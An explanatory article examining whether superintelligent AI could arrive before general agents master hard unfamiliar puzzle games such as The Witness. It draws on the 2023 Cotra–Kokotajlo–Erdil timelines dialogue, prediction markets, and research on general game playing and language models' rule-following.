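# Will superintelligent AI arrive before general game-playing agents master hard puzzle games?

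## What the forecast claims

Researchers have used games to measure artificial intelligence (AI) for most of the field's history because games are easy to run and score. Programs now beat the best humans at chess and Go, but most of those programs play only one game, or a few closely related ones, whose rules the engineers knew in advance. A person can work out the rules of a game nobody has explained and be good at it within a week.

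The forecast is that superintelligent AGI will arrive before a general agent that can pick up a hard, unfamiliar puzzle game and finish it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a capable human can, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The forecast differs from the usual view, since people tend to expect AI to master games early. AI Impacts' *Atari early* (2020), a note on how experts' predictions about Atari games had fared, counts games among the "early tasks" that help check how far to trust the same experts about human-level science and the end of human labour.

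That statement is a composite rather than a quotation, and forecasters with similar views commit only to parts of it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gave about a 20% chance that an AI would match a top human player at a complicated new game by the end of the year. In the same list she gave 10% to the near-full automation of AI research and 5% to an AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in every domain. Her higher odds for games don't settle which would come first. The 20% could hardly have been lower than the 5%, because an AI that beats every leading expert would also match a top player. Her definition of automated research doesn't mention games, so some of the 10% could cover futures where AI automates AI research but still plays badly, and she doesn't estimate how much.

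### The terms, with one game to try them on

Here, a hard puzzle game is one whose levels require players to discover rules, have an insight or make long, exact plans, and which many adults fail to finish unaided. Jonathan Blow's *The Witness* (2016) is a good example. The player walks around an island covered in panels, each showing a small maze or grid, and draws a line through each one from a round starting point to an exit. The player has to work out the rules without any text. Some panels have black and white squares, and after a few failures the player realises that the line has to separate the colours. Dots mark places the line must cross, and shapes like Tetris pieces describe the region it must enclose. Later panels mix these symbols, and partly understanding a rule is no longer enough. In some places the clue is in the surroundings, and the right line follows the branches of a nearby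 tree or the edge of a shadow.

Erik Demaine, a computer scientist who has studied the game's complexity, makes the same point in *Mathematicians tried to prove how hard The Witness is*: part of playing is figuring out what the clues mean. Once somebody knows, a small panel is a search problem, and an ordinary program can try lines until one works. (*Stephen's Sausage Roll*, another favourite of puzzle players, is hard in a different place. The rules fit in a sentence or two, and one careless push can ruin a long plan.)

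A general game player is one system that can play many different games, including games it was not built or trained for. The academic field of general game playing sets an easier task. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, a general game playing system should play any game whose rules it receives, and *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) likewise describes agents that interpret a new game's rules at runtime. An agent given the rules of *The Witness* would skip much of the challenge, which is working them out. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, and his colleagues set a harder standard. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, the AI would learn a new game from scratch in roughly the time a skilled human takes, perhaps tens of hours, without prior exposure or massive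 simulation.

Such a player uses in-context learning and transfer. In-context learning means improving during use, from what the model has just seen, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). A model that fails six panels and then handles the squares correctly has learned in context. Transfer means using what was learned on one kind of task to do another, as when a lifetime of mazes and crosswords helps someone on Blow's island. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra returned to her predictions and wrote that in-context learning is the main reason game play interests her.

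Mastery means finishing the whole game unaided, in about as much time or as many actions as a skilled human would need. "Human level" can mean far less. Manifold's prediction market question *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games* only requires an AI that hasn't practised to match an amateur who hasn't either, in a little over half of games. The question's author concedes that this "might be very badly". An AI could therefore satisfy the question without ever finishing a hard puzzle game. Another Manifold question is much stricter, requiring an AI to finish at least 90% of big-budget games within the mean human completion time, but it excludes games from independent studios, which make most hard puzzle games, including *The Witness*.

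Finishing the game could mean just reaching its ending, or also completing the Challenge, an optional sequence of 14 line puzzles deep in the island's mountain. A player can reach the ending without ever finding the Challenge, which a Kotaku writer failed dozens of times over five days. Mastery here means only reaching the ending.

### The definitional objection

Taken at face value, the forecast contradicts itself. A superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, and some humans finish *The Witness*, so an AI that can finish the game must exist by the time superintelligence does. Changing the definition of superintelligence doesn't help much. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. Most large organisations employ somebody who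 is good at puzzles, so such a system should also be able to finish the game.

The word "virtually" allows for exceptions, but puzzle games would be harder to defend as an exception than a physical skill such as juggling. A defender would have to explain how a system could out-think the world's physicists yet fail to infer, from thirty attempts, what some coloured squares mean. It would be strange to call a system superintelligent if it couldn't infer hidden rules from experiments, since that is close to what scientists do.

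Some people also argue in the other direction, from games to general intelligence. Togelius says in NYU Tandon's *How games teach AI to learn for itself* that if a system could reliably play the top hundred games on a sales chart, "we would have something akin to general intelligence". A trader on Manifold called a player of arbitrary games, in real time and without training, "essentially the strong form of AGI". Together, the arguments in both directions imply that AGI arrives no later than broad game mastery, and broad game mastery no later than superintelligence. AGI could then arrive before game mastery, but superintelligence could not. The claim that game mastery requires AGI is the weaker of the two, because Togelius starts from a hundred varied games, and a system might master every hard puzzle game while being very bad at shooters, negotiation and everything outside games.

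### Four readings that survive the objection

**AGI means valuable work.** The contradiction disappears if the milestone covers work but not games. Cotra, for example, counts AI research as almost fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. Superintelligence would then mean doing such work far better than any human team. A system could reach that level and still fail at hard puzzle games, provided that AI can automate research without transferring what it learns to new tasks as humans do.

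Togelius and his colleagues give a reason to take this reading seriously, although they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that programming is a kind of game, with clear rules, definite goals and immediate feedback from tests, and that models are good at it because they have trained on so much of it. They expect a system that can't handle a novel video game to cope badly with the real world too. The answer depends on whether AI research is more like programming or more like the real world. Cotra's August 2026 scoring slightly supports this reading, since she found mathematics well ahead of her January expectations and game play only "a bit ahead". But her expectations for mathematics may simply have been too low.

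The reading would be confirmed if a company passed the staffing test while its best model, in an ordinary harness (the software between model and game that supplies observations, memory, tools and controls), kept failing at puzzle games released after its training. The reading is wrong if the model used to pass the test also finishes the games, or if an older model already had.

**The ability exists but nobody has shown it.** Finishing a long puzzle game takes many model calls, and few customers will pay for them. Cotra found a similar problem in August 2026, when she couldn't establish whether any AI had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish. Every component seemed to be available, but she suspected that the setup and computing might cost more than anyone wants to spend on a birthday party. Similarly, nobody might bother to demonstrate that AI can finish puzzle games until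 after superintelligence arrives.

If the developer keeps the old model, someone can check this later by running that model, without further training, on a puzzle game it has never seen. Finishing the game would show that the model had the ability all along, and failing with a fair harness and a generous budget would show that it did not.

**General models overtake the game specialists.** On this reading, the forecast compares research on general models with research on specialised game players. Specialists have built remarkable players, but these don't transfer to other games. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 through large-scale self-play, using structured data from the game instead of screen images; engineers must redesign or retrain such a system before it can play another game. *Learning to Play* points out that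 even AlphaZero, which learned several board games by one method, needed hand-designed input and output layers. General models improve for commercial reasons unrelated to puzzles, so superintelligence could well arrive before the specialists build their own system that masters hard puzzle games.

This version is coherent but much weaker than the original claim, because it allows the general model to master the games before it becomes superintelligent. It holds if the first system to finish an unseen hard puzzle game is a general model with no special training for games, and fails if a dedicated game agent finishes one first. A win by a hybrid would be harder to classify. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 as combining an existing game-playing model with the reasoning of Gemini, the company's general model. If a system like that won,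 one would have to replace each half in turn and see which replacement made it fail.

Someone who wants time to prepare may not care which comes first. They want a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the event it is used to predict, and early enough to act on. If an AI masters hard puzzle games in March and superintelligence arrives in May, the games came first, but two months is too little warning to be useful.

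A Manifold question shows how one might measure such a gap, though between AGI and superintelligence rather than for games. The count starts in the month when a poll first has a majority saying that AGI exists. If seven months pass without a majority saying the same of superintelligence, the question resolves no. The polls record opinion, so the count could start early or late. Cotra's main route to her 5% scenario is about as quick, with AI research automated in mid-2026 and the expert-beating system in existence by December.

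For superintelligence to arrive within a few months of AI mastering hard puzzle games, AI would have to speed up its own development. Genewein and colleagues take that possibility seriously but don't predict it. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or roughly threefold in six months. That seems too little to take a system from finishing *The Witness* to out-thinking a large organisation. Game scores can rise faster. On ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score went from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, but superintelligence would take a larger advance. If the two events turn out to be a few months apart, that would support the short-gap reading of the forecast, while a gap of several years would refute it.

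### When has an AI mastered a game?

All of these tests depend on someone declaring that an AI has mastered a game, and the rules of the trial can determine whether that happens.

Cotra's condition is a generic harness. A custom harness could convert each panel of *The Witness* into a table of symbols, so the model would no longer have to find the panel, read it, or notice that the shadow matters. If the harness also included a tool that searches for valid lines, the model would have little left to do. Traders on Manifold have debated the same issue for shooters, where a harness could include an aiming program. The programmer who blogs as vjeux has set a stricter condition for his challenge to finish *Gambonanza*, a turn-based game inspired by chess. The AI must read pixels and move a mouse, and it may use no logic specific to the game. Togelius and his colleagues report that performance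 drops sharply without custom harnesses.

Contamination is the presence of a test's content or solutions in a model's training data. It makes the running example, *The Witness*, an unreliable test, because players have been publishing its solutions for ten years. A model that separates the coloured squares at the first attempt may have worked the rule out or may have read it, and its play would look the same either way. A game counts as unseen only if the training data contains neither the game nor its guides, videos and source code. This is why vjeux reserves the right to switch games if *Gambonanza* enters the training sets, and why ARC Prize keeps its test games private. Lukas Donkers told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, "It’s easy to solve a puzzle if you’ve seen it before". A commenter on Manifold's *When will an AI figure out how to beat Factorio?* argued that if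 an AI were trained on every existing game, somebody would have to make a new one to test it.

The Challenge is timed, unlike most puzzles in *The Witness*. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* cites results in which models' scores on fast 3D games drop sharply when the game keeps running while the model thinks. A model that can solve the rest of the game at its own pace could therefore fail the Challenge just because it is too slow.

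Cotra thinks computation is the fairest way to compare how efficiently a model and a child learn a game. Her rough figures are 10^15 operations a second for a child's brain and 4 × 10^11 for each token, or word fragment, that a frontier model processes. A model could therefore process up to 2,500 tokens for every second the child plays without counting as the less efficient learner. This is a very lenient standard, under which a run that looks hopeless by the clock might still look excellent. It also rests on an estimate for the brain that could be off by orders of magnitude.

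The number of attempts can matter as much as any of this. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will AI be capable of completing The Legend of Zelda (NES)*, one documented success was enough, whatever the failure rate. An agent with a 5% chance of finishing on each independent run has about a 92% chance of finishing at least once in fifty. Cotra's target for card games is a win rate, so an agent can't meet it by retrying until it wins once. In *The Witness*, most wrong lines carry no penalty, so an agent can keep guessing within a single run until a panel lights up. It could finish the game this way without learning what the squares mean, and only a count of its actions would show that it had guessed.

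## The 2023 dialogue on unfamiliar games and AI timelines

*AI Timelines*, a written debate held on the forum LessWrong in 2023, includes a detailed argument that AI could take over research before it can learn an unfamiliar game. The three-hour debate was mostly about jobs and how soon AI would transform the economy. Oliver Habryka moderated, and the forecasters were Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI.

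Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, whether or not employers used it. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively. Because the milestone leaves out 1% of jobs, an AI could reach it and still be very bad at hard puzzle games.

All three gave weight to the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power it takes to train a transformative AI and when somebody will have it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010. Cotra's version, from 2020, had a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's later model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which helped to shorten Cotra's estimate. She had once thought that models might need expensive training on long tasks, mainly to give them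 "the skill of efficiently learning very new things". That skill seemed less important if AI only had to speed up machine-learning research. Her forecast therefore moved earlier partly because she no longer required the ability that an unfamiliar game tests.

Erdil thought there was a 50% chance that, in thirty years, Davidson's model would seem to have captured most of what mattered. He would more or less agree with Cotra if the model was right, but if it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI, and he put a one in three chance on the jobs milestone taking more than 75 years.

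### The thought experiment

Cotra asked Erdil how his AI timelines would change if he saw a particular demonstration in 2025. In this hypothetical, developers train an AI to learn new video games by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it receives. In every training episode, the AI tries to play a game it has never seen and receives its score as the reward. The training games might be platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. The developers then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game that wasn't in its training, and it becomes decent after about a "subjective hour of messing around".

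This is a much lower bar than mastering *The Witness*, because the AI only has to play decently and doesn't have to finish anything. The difficulty is also different, since a shooter demands quick reactions and its rules are fairly easy to guess. Both games require in-context learning.

Erdil said he would probably update substantially towards Cotra's view. According to the closing summary, which all three forecasters approved, Cotra would in turn move to timelines like Kokotajlo's if she saw extreme transfer work. Taken at face value, that would cut each of their estimates to about a third, from 40 years to 13 and from 13 to 4. Kokotajlo didn't consider extreme transfer a crux. (Habryka's introduction claims that much better transfer would substantially shorten everyone's timelines, but the closing summary is the better guide to Kokotajlo, since he signed off on it.)

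Cotra and Erdil would learn much less from a failure to produce the demonstration, because neither expected a large improvement in transfer in the next few years. Cotra could keep her forecast for AI research even if AI failed at unfamiliar games.

### How research could come first

Cotra noted that humans evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah but can use the same brains to build rockets and run companies. She called this savannah-to-boardroom generalisation, and thought language models had nothing like it. GPT-3 could translate a sentence after seeing a couple of examples, but it had learned English and French in training, and the examples only showed it that the task was translation. GPT-4 was better and could pick up some new parlour games, if they really weren't in its training data. But its in-context learning was still "quite subhuman" compared with its coding.

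Her argument that this need not hold up AI research runs roughly as follows:

1. Models will go on learning unfamiliar things less efficiently than people do.
2. An AI company can work around this by training a model directly on machine-learning engineering and AI research. The model also starts with a great deal of knowledge from its general training, and it can write down lessons from its mistakes and look them up later.
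3. The result is very good at this work without being good at new things in general. Cotra compared it to a grizzly bear, which has the instincts for catching salmon built in.
4. Once the company has reorganised its work around these systems, they speed up its research.
5. The faster research finds what was missing, including an algorithm that can transfer what it learns as widely as a human does.

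She expected all of this to happen within a few years, by the end of which AI would have met every plausible definition of AGI. The automated researcher would arrive at the third or fourth step, and a general agent that can learn a hard puzzle game would arrive at the fifth, or at least wouldn't have to arrive before it.

Cotra wouldn't have described this as AGI arriving before mastery of games. She disliked the term AGI because she thought that what people reasonably mean by it would come only after AI had started to transform the world. The AI systems she compared to grizzly bears would count as AGI only if the term means the ability to do valuable work. Under that definition, the dialogue supports the forecast that AGI will come before mastery of games. It doesn't support the stronger claim that superintelligence will come first, because in her account the abilities those systems lack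 arrive as part of the same acceleration.

Kokotajlo agreed with most of the argument but expected faster progress. He was working on a capabilities team at OpenAI and guessed that his team could move about ten times as fast if it had an AI that did a remote engineer's job at ten times human speed. Cotra thought a system that looked like an engineer would at first provide a much smaller speedup, because people would have to fix its faults and learn how to use it. She also thought weak transfer would leave "awkward gaps". She gave a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's median scenario or something faster, and a 15% chance to Erdil's or something slower.

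### The disputed premise

Erdil accepted that transfer would stay weak but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He expected the systems of 2033 to be very good at some things and to fail bizarrely at others. As research engineers, they might lose track of a long chain of reasoning, fail to debug complicated code that ran badly, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. Engineers would benefit greatly from them but still have to do part of the work. The same gaps would keep AI from replacing people throughout the economy. His example was a report that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe, though he admitted this was only an anecdote.

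Cotra and Erdil differed on whether AI research is a narrow enough job to train for directly. Cotra thought a company could build a system that does AI research without human-like transfer. Erdil thought a system that could do the whole job would need most of the other abilities too.

Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in stages and asked how likely everyone would consider AGI by 2027 after each one. He offered it as a thought experiment, not as his median forecast.

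| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a larger model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a model that plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: agents that roughly double researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
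| Early 2026: AI does basically all of an AI company's machine-learning research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The early 2025 stage, the one with the games, raised Erdil's estimate only from 12% to 15%. He had said that a game demonstration would change his mind, but he assumed that these games would mostly resemble ones the model had already seen, so playing them wouldn't show much transfer. He cares less about how well an AI plays than about how different the game is from what it was trained on.

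Erdil's largest jump, from 30% to 95%, came when AI took over the research. He had read this as AI doing basically all the work of running an AI company, which he couldn't easily imagine without AGI. This surprised Cotra, who had expected him to agree that AI able to do machine-learning research autonomously couldn't necessarily do everything else. He replied that if the system automated the research but couldn't take over the rest of the company, his figure would be far below 95% and might hardly rise from 30%. He also said he didn't expect such a system, though Cotra's argument depends on one.

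Her premise is more convincing for engineering than for research as a whole. Writing and debugging code gives quick feedback, and a model can practise it endlessly. Deciding what to try next is harder to practise, because a good research question is by definition one that nobody has answered, so weak transfer should be the biggest handicap there. Kokotajlo answered that AI could speed research up a lot by doing the engineering, even with poor research taste. That seems right, but it is a better argument for a faster human-led research team than for a company that can do without its researchers.

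Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a more concrete disagreement. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers he needed within 4 years, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't within 15. Kokotajlo would still design the experiments and interpret the results, so even if he were right, that wouldn't show that AI can do research alone.

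A second disagreement was over how much automating AI research would speed it up. Habryka wondered how much ten times as many engineers would help if most progress came from bigger computers. Kokotajlo thought about half of progress came from better algorithms and that plenty of improvements were still within reach. If he was wrong, automated researchers could run short of computing power for their experiments before they found an algorithm with human-like transfer, leaving AI poor at unfamiliar games for much longer than Cotra's few years.

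### How the forecasts held up

Parts of Erdil's median scenario turned out too slow. He had suggested AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and Planned Obsolescence notes that models did so in 2025. In comments under the dialogue, he shortened his median for the jobs milestone from 40 years to 30, mentioning AI companies' revenue in particular. He didn't shorten it further because he thought progress on agency and on staying coherent over long tasks was fairly close to trend.

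In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) shortened his estimate again, to about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance within ten. He kept the same premise about research, arguing that real research jobs are messier than just writing code and reasoning about results, so automating AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. He also returned to the point about computing power. If AI multiplied the thinking that goes into research without a matching increase in experiments and data, he expected the shortage of those to stop the acceleration.

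He called his arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. If the arguments failed, he thought such a speedup would be about as likely as not. Together, the two figures imply that he gave the arguments roughly an 80% chance of holding.

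Cotra moved in the same direction for a different reason. After the dialogue, she funded tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected models to need two or three years to reach the top scores, but by about the start of 2025 they seemed on course to do it in half that time. A researcher commenting on Habryka and colleagues' dialogue put himself at the geometric midpoint between Cotra's original view and Kokotajlo's, which would be about 7 years based on their original medians. Cotra said she was now close to his view.

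The lack of useful AI assistants pushed her the other way. She had expected AI that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it before AI that could do hour-long coding tasks, but the coding came first. She told Kokotajlo that if she had seen both the assistants and the faster benchmark progress, her timelines would have matched his.

This pattern is some evidence against the view that general ability improves all at once, and it fits the grizzly bear rather well. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning models, which improved greatly at mathematics, logic and coding without becoming able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company said the experience had lengthened his timelines to AGI, because he had thought that skills might spread from tasks that are easy to check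 to tasks that aren't. Cotra's argument doesn't depend on that spread, because it requires improvement only in the skills used in AI research, which include coding.

Kokotajlo changed his mind least, keeping 2027 as his median year for AGI in the same round of comments. He predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would write machine-learning papers that were often buggy and almost always unimportant, and he expected reliable automated research about two years later. A few years after the dialogue, he judged that events had roughly reached the late 2025 stage of his scenario, some months behind schedule.

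In early 2026 Cotra, by then at the evaluation group METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Her August review found that AI was reaching milestones across five fields 30–50% faster than she had predicted, and that one of her two game forecasts had already been met. She thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was still possible that year. But she warned against raising its probability mechanically, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

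Cotra and Erdil's shared assumption of weak in-context learning still had support in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a test in which models repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, and showed little evidence of learning from experience. The test measures improvement across repeated plays, so a model could do badly on it and still work out a new game's rules on the first attempt. The result also came two months before the large September jump on ARC-AGI-3.

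### Barnett's question

Peter Barnett turned Cotra's thought experiment into a Manifold prediction market, *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*. Traders bet on whether, before 2026, an AI would reach human-level performance after an hour with a type of game it had never played. If the level was unclear, Barnett would ask three people who knew the game and go with the majority.

Some of Barnett's conditions are looser than Cotra's. Her AI had to practise learning new games by reinforcement learning, while his could be trained in any way and needn't have played a game before. One new type of game was enough. When a trader on Manifold asked about an AI that handled *Civilization* but got stuck on *StarCraft*, Barnett said it would count, provided its developers had trained it on neither type. The AI must not have played the new type of game, but it may have read guides to it. A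 language model that had read twenty years of advice on shooters could qualify, although the game would not be unseen in the sense used here. However, Barnett's "human level" is probably more demanding than Cotra's "decent".

The market price fell from 39% on 16 April 2025 to 26% on 12 July. The approaching deadline could explain most of that fall without traders becoming more pessimistic. If they had thought success equally likely in each remaining month, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price to about 28%. The other two points mean very little in a play-money market with only 56 traders. One trader had called the task "surely" AGI-hard, the view that Cotra's argument for automated research was meant to get around.

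The question still had more than five months to run in July, so that month's price was not an outcome. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which appeared in 2025, was an obvious candidate for a yes because it could play some 3D games outside its training. Popular Science reports that Togelius and his colleagues still thought such models needed to improve before they matched a human gamer, but Barnett required only one game rather than their hundred. To meet his standard, someone would have had to give SIMA 2 a type of game it had never played, let it play for an hour, and compare the result with a human's.

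## Research on agents that play games they have not seen

Researchers were writing programs to play unfamiliar games long before language models existed. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) traces the idea to Jacques Pitrat, who in 1968 defined a model for two-player games on rectangular boards with nothing hidden from either player. More systems followed from the 1990s, including Metagamer and Zillions of Games. The field became known as general game playing, and people in it tend to see it as a necessary step towards AGI. How much a program's success shows about its general ability depends on what its designers give it before the first move.

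### One small game, three kinds of player

In a hypothetical game, the player starts on the middle square of a five-square corridor, with a key at the left end and a door at the right end. Each turn the player steps one square left or right, and wins by reaching the door with the key within six turns. The only winning sequence is two steps left, then four steps right.

In the General Game Playing competition, which Stanford researchers started in 2005, a program receives the rules just before play, written in a logic language called the Game Description Language. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) describes the language in detail. Each game is a text file of facts and rules. In a game with a corridor and a key, one rule might read `(<= (next (at 2)) (true (at 3)) (does player left))`, meaning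 that a player who is on square 3 and moves left will be on square 2 next. Other rules give the legal moves and the winning condition. A careless reader may miss that the program discards the old position after every turn and builds a new one from the rules, so the key disappears unless a rule carries it forward.

The program therefore has the complete rules of the corridor and only has to find good moves. It can search for them by trying each legal move, working out the position that follows, and continuing from there. Six turns allow only 64 sequences, but chess allows far too many to list. The most successful competitors therefore played large numbers of quick, partly random games from the current position and favoured the moves that led to the best results. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

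The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014 and used simple arcade games, withheld the rules and supplied a simulator. At each turn the program sees where the objects are, a number for each object's type, the actions it can take and the score. It can also copy the current state, try an action in the copy and look at the result. In the corridor, a program might simulate two steps right and find that touching the door does nothing. It might then simulate two steps left, after which the key vanishes from the list of objects, and four steps right, after which the game ends in a win. It has found the solution without necessarily forming any idea that keys open doors. (It has about 40 milliseconds to choose each move, so in a larger game it can't look nearly so far ahead.)

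*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* lists what an agent has to learn when, like someone who has just bought a game, it gets only a screen and some controls: how the game responds to the controls, which visual cues matter and how to repair a strategy that fails. Such an agent has to experiment, and experiments can use up turns it needs. A player who visits the door first has used two of the six turns and can no longer win without starting again. A failure can also be hard to diagnose, because an agent standing at a locked door may have misread the picture, planned badly or pressed the right button at the wrong moment.

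A human player has a large advantage here because the key looks like a key. If the artist had drawn two coloured blobs instead, the player would have to experiment too.

The two competitions test generality, because engineers can't tailor a program to a game they haven't seen. But they mostly test general planning. A program could win either one and still be unable to solve the first panel of *The Witness*, where it would be given neither the rules nor a separate copy of the game for trying out moves.

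### Why Agent57 and MuZero don't count

Google DeepMind built several systems that each learned dozens of games, and people sometimes regard them as general game players. Google DeepMind's (2026) retrospective on its games research starts with the Deep Q-Network, which learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels without game-specific engineering. Agent57 followed in 2020 and beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

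MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, learned by playing against copies of itself, which, as Scientific American explains, requires the rules of each game before training starts. MuZero learned chess, Go, shogi and the Atari games without being given rules to plan with. It built its own model of what its moves would lead to and used that model to search for good moves.

In both cases, though, only the training method is general. The researchers trained a separate player for each game and measured its score after it had played that game an enormous number of times. MuZero would solve the corridor by playing it over and over until its model predicted that going left first leads to a win. The same trained network would have to start again on a game about pushing boxes. Agent57's results on 57 games are therefore more like those of 57 specialists trained the same way than those of one player who can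 play a new game.

NYU Tandon notes that an agent trained to play one game may become useless at that same game if the colours or positions on the screen shift.

### Togelius's argument about AGI

Julian Togelius, Graham Todd, Sam Earle and Georgios Yannakakis argue from this history that AI's famous victories in games give a misleading picture of progress, because the ability to learn a new game is much better evidence of general intelligence than excelling at an old one. Their position paper, *What can we learn about AGI from game AI?*, was announced by Togelius in February 2026 on the mailing list *Computational Intelligence and Games*.

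Games suit this purpose because together they draw on a wide range of abilities, including spatial reasoning, long-term planning, social intuition and learning by trial and error. They are also "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense", according to the paper, as quoted by Popular Science. Human players bring years of experience with objects to a new game. Babies take 18 to 24 months to learn to recognise and identify individual objects, and game designers can assume that players already have this skill. An AI playing *Minecraft* may know when to jump between blocks without any concept of what jumping is.

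The paper then goes through the main ways of building a player and finds each of them unsuited to unseen games:

- **Reinforcement learning** needs millions or billions of simulated plays and tends to produce an agent that knows only the situations it trained on.
- **Planning** by search is more general, but it depends on a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide.
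- **Language models** have trained on text, with little in it that resembles a sequence of game states and actions. They also lack a way to accumulate and refine knowledge over a long session.

Popular Science illustrates the first problem by comparing an agent with a human player. An agent that learns through a form of curiosity may need four million keyboard interactions to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while an average human usually figures out even new mechanics in under ten hours. The comparison is loose because finishing a game is different from understanding its mechanics. Measured in hours, the agent is also only about four times slower. The number of actions is more informative, since the agent performs about 30 every second.

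Popular Science quotes the authors as expecting "almost certain failure" whenever a language model plays a game that is new to it. Togelius updated a seven-year game AI benchmark so that language models could play it, and later said of them in an interview, NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

*GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, shows how such an update works. It takes more than a hundred games from the General Video Game AI framework and turns each position into structured text. The model chooses a move from the text, and the researchers record how often it wins, how efficiently it moves and how many of its steps are useful. The models followed rules inconsistently, but their task was harder than that of the competition's search programs because they had no simulator. In the corridor, the search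 program could try the locked door in a copy of the game without using any real turns, while the language model would have to use two to learn the same thing.

The authors infer from this that AGI is far away, since the real world is less controlled than any video game. They propose the top-100 test described earlier, with games from Steam or the iOS App Store, and write that the field is "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" it. They doubt that current methods suit the problem and think solving it may take entirely new architectures.

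The failure of language models at a set of games in 2025 shows only that those models were bad at those games. To conclude that AGI is far away, one must also believe that the failures have a deep cause which further training won't fix. The best candidate is the claimed effect of training data, that models which learned from text have no real grasp of how a game's state changes when somebody acts.

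### Can a language model follow the rules?

Świechowski and colleagues tested something very close to that claim. They gave four language models games written in the Game Description Language and asked them to simulate play. In the simplest task, the model receives a position and the players' moves and must write out the full next position. The other tasks ask for every legal move, the position after several turns, or a valid sequence of moves and its result. An exact simulator checks the answers, and there is no human baseline.

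The 35 games included chess, checkers and versions of *Pac-Man* and *Snake*. A model might know from its training how a rook moves without reading the rule, so the researchers ran every task a second time, replacing words like "cell" and "capture" with numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words or random strings. This disguised the rules in roughly the same way that the coloured blobs disguised the corridor.

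This is how often each model got the whole next position right, with no missing or extra facts:

| Model | All 35 games | Checkers | Chess | *Snake* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 85% | 80% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 25% | 15% | 0% |

Even Llama's wrong answers were mostly close to correct. Its answers for *Snake* overlapped with the correct set of facts by about 94% on average, but none was perfect. Typical errors in the study included inventing rules and keeping facts that should have been removed.

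Listing the legal moves was noticeably harder, and accuracy fell as the models had to track more turns. Some decline is inevitable. If a model gets each turn right 95.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it has the correct position after ten turns about 64% of the time, and after fifty turns about 10%. These errors matter a lot for planning, because a player of *Stephen's Sausage Roll* who has to imagine forty pushes before making the first one gets no corrections along the way. They matter less in ordinary play, where the game shows the player the current position after every move.

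Three of the four models did well in most of the settings, which is evidence against the idea that training on text leaves a model unable to represent how a game changes. All four dated from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the study didn't test whether the models could win or work out a rule that nobody had written down.

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) comes closer to actual play. Its games are newly generated, so a model's training data can't include strategy guides for them, and each opponent is an agent trained on that particular game by reinforcement learning. Ordinary language models won 7–9% of their games. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won 31–36%. The trained agent outplayed the models in most of their losses, and few losses came from formatting errors.

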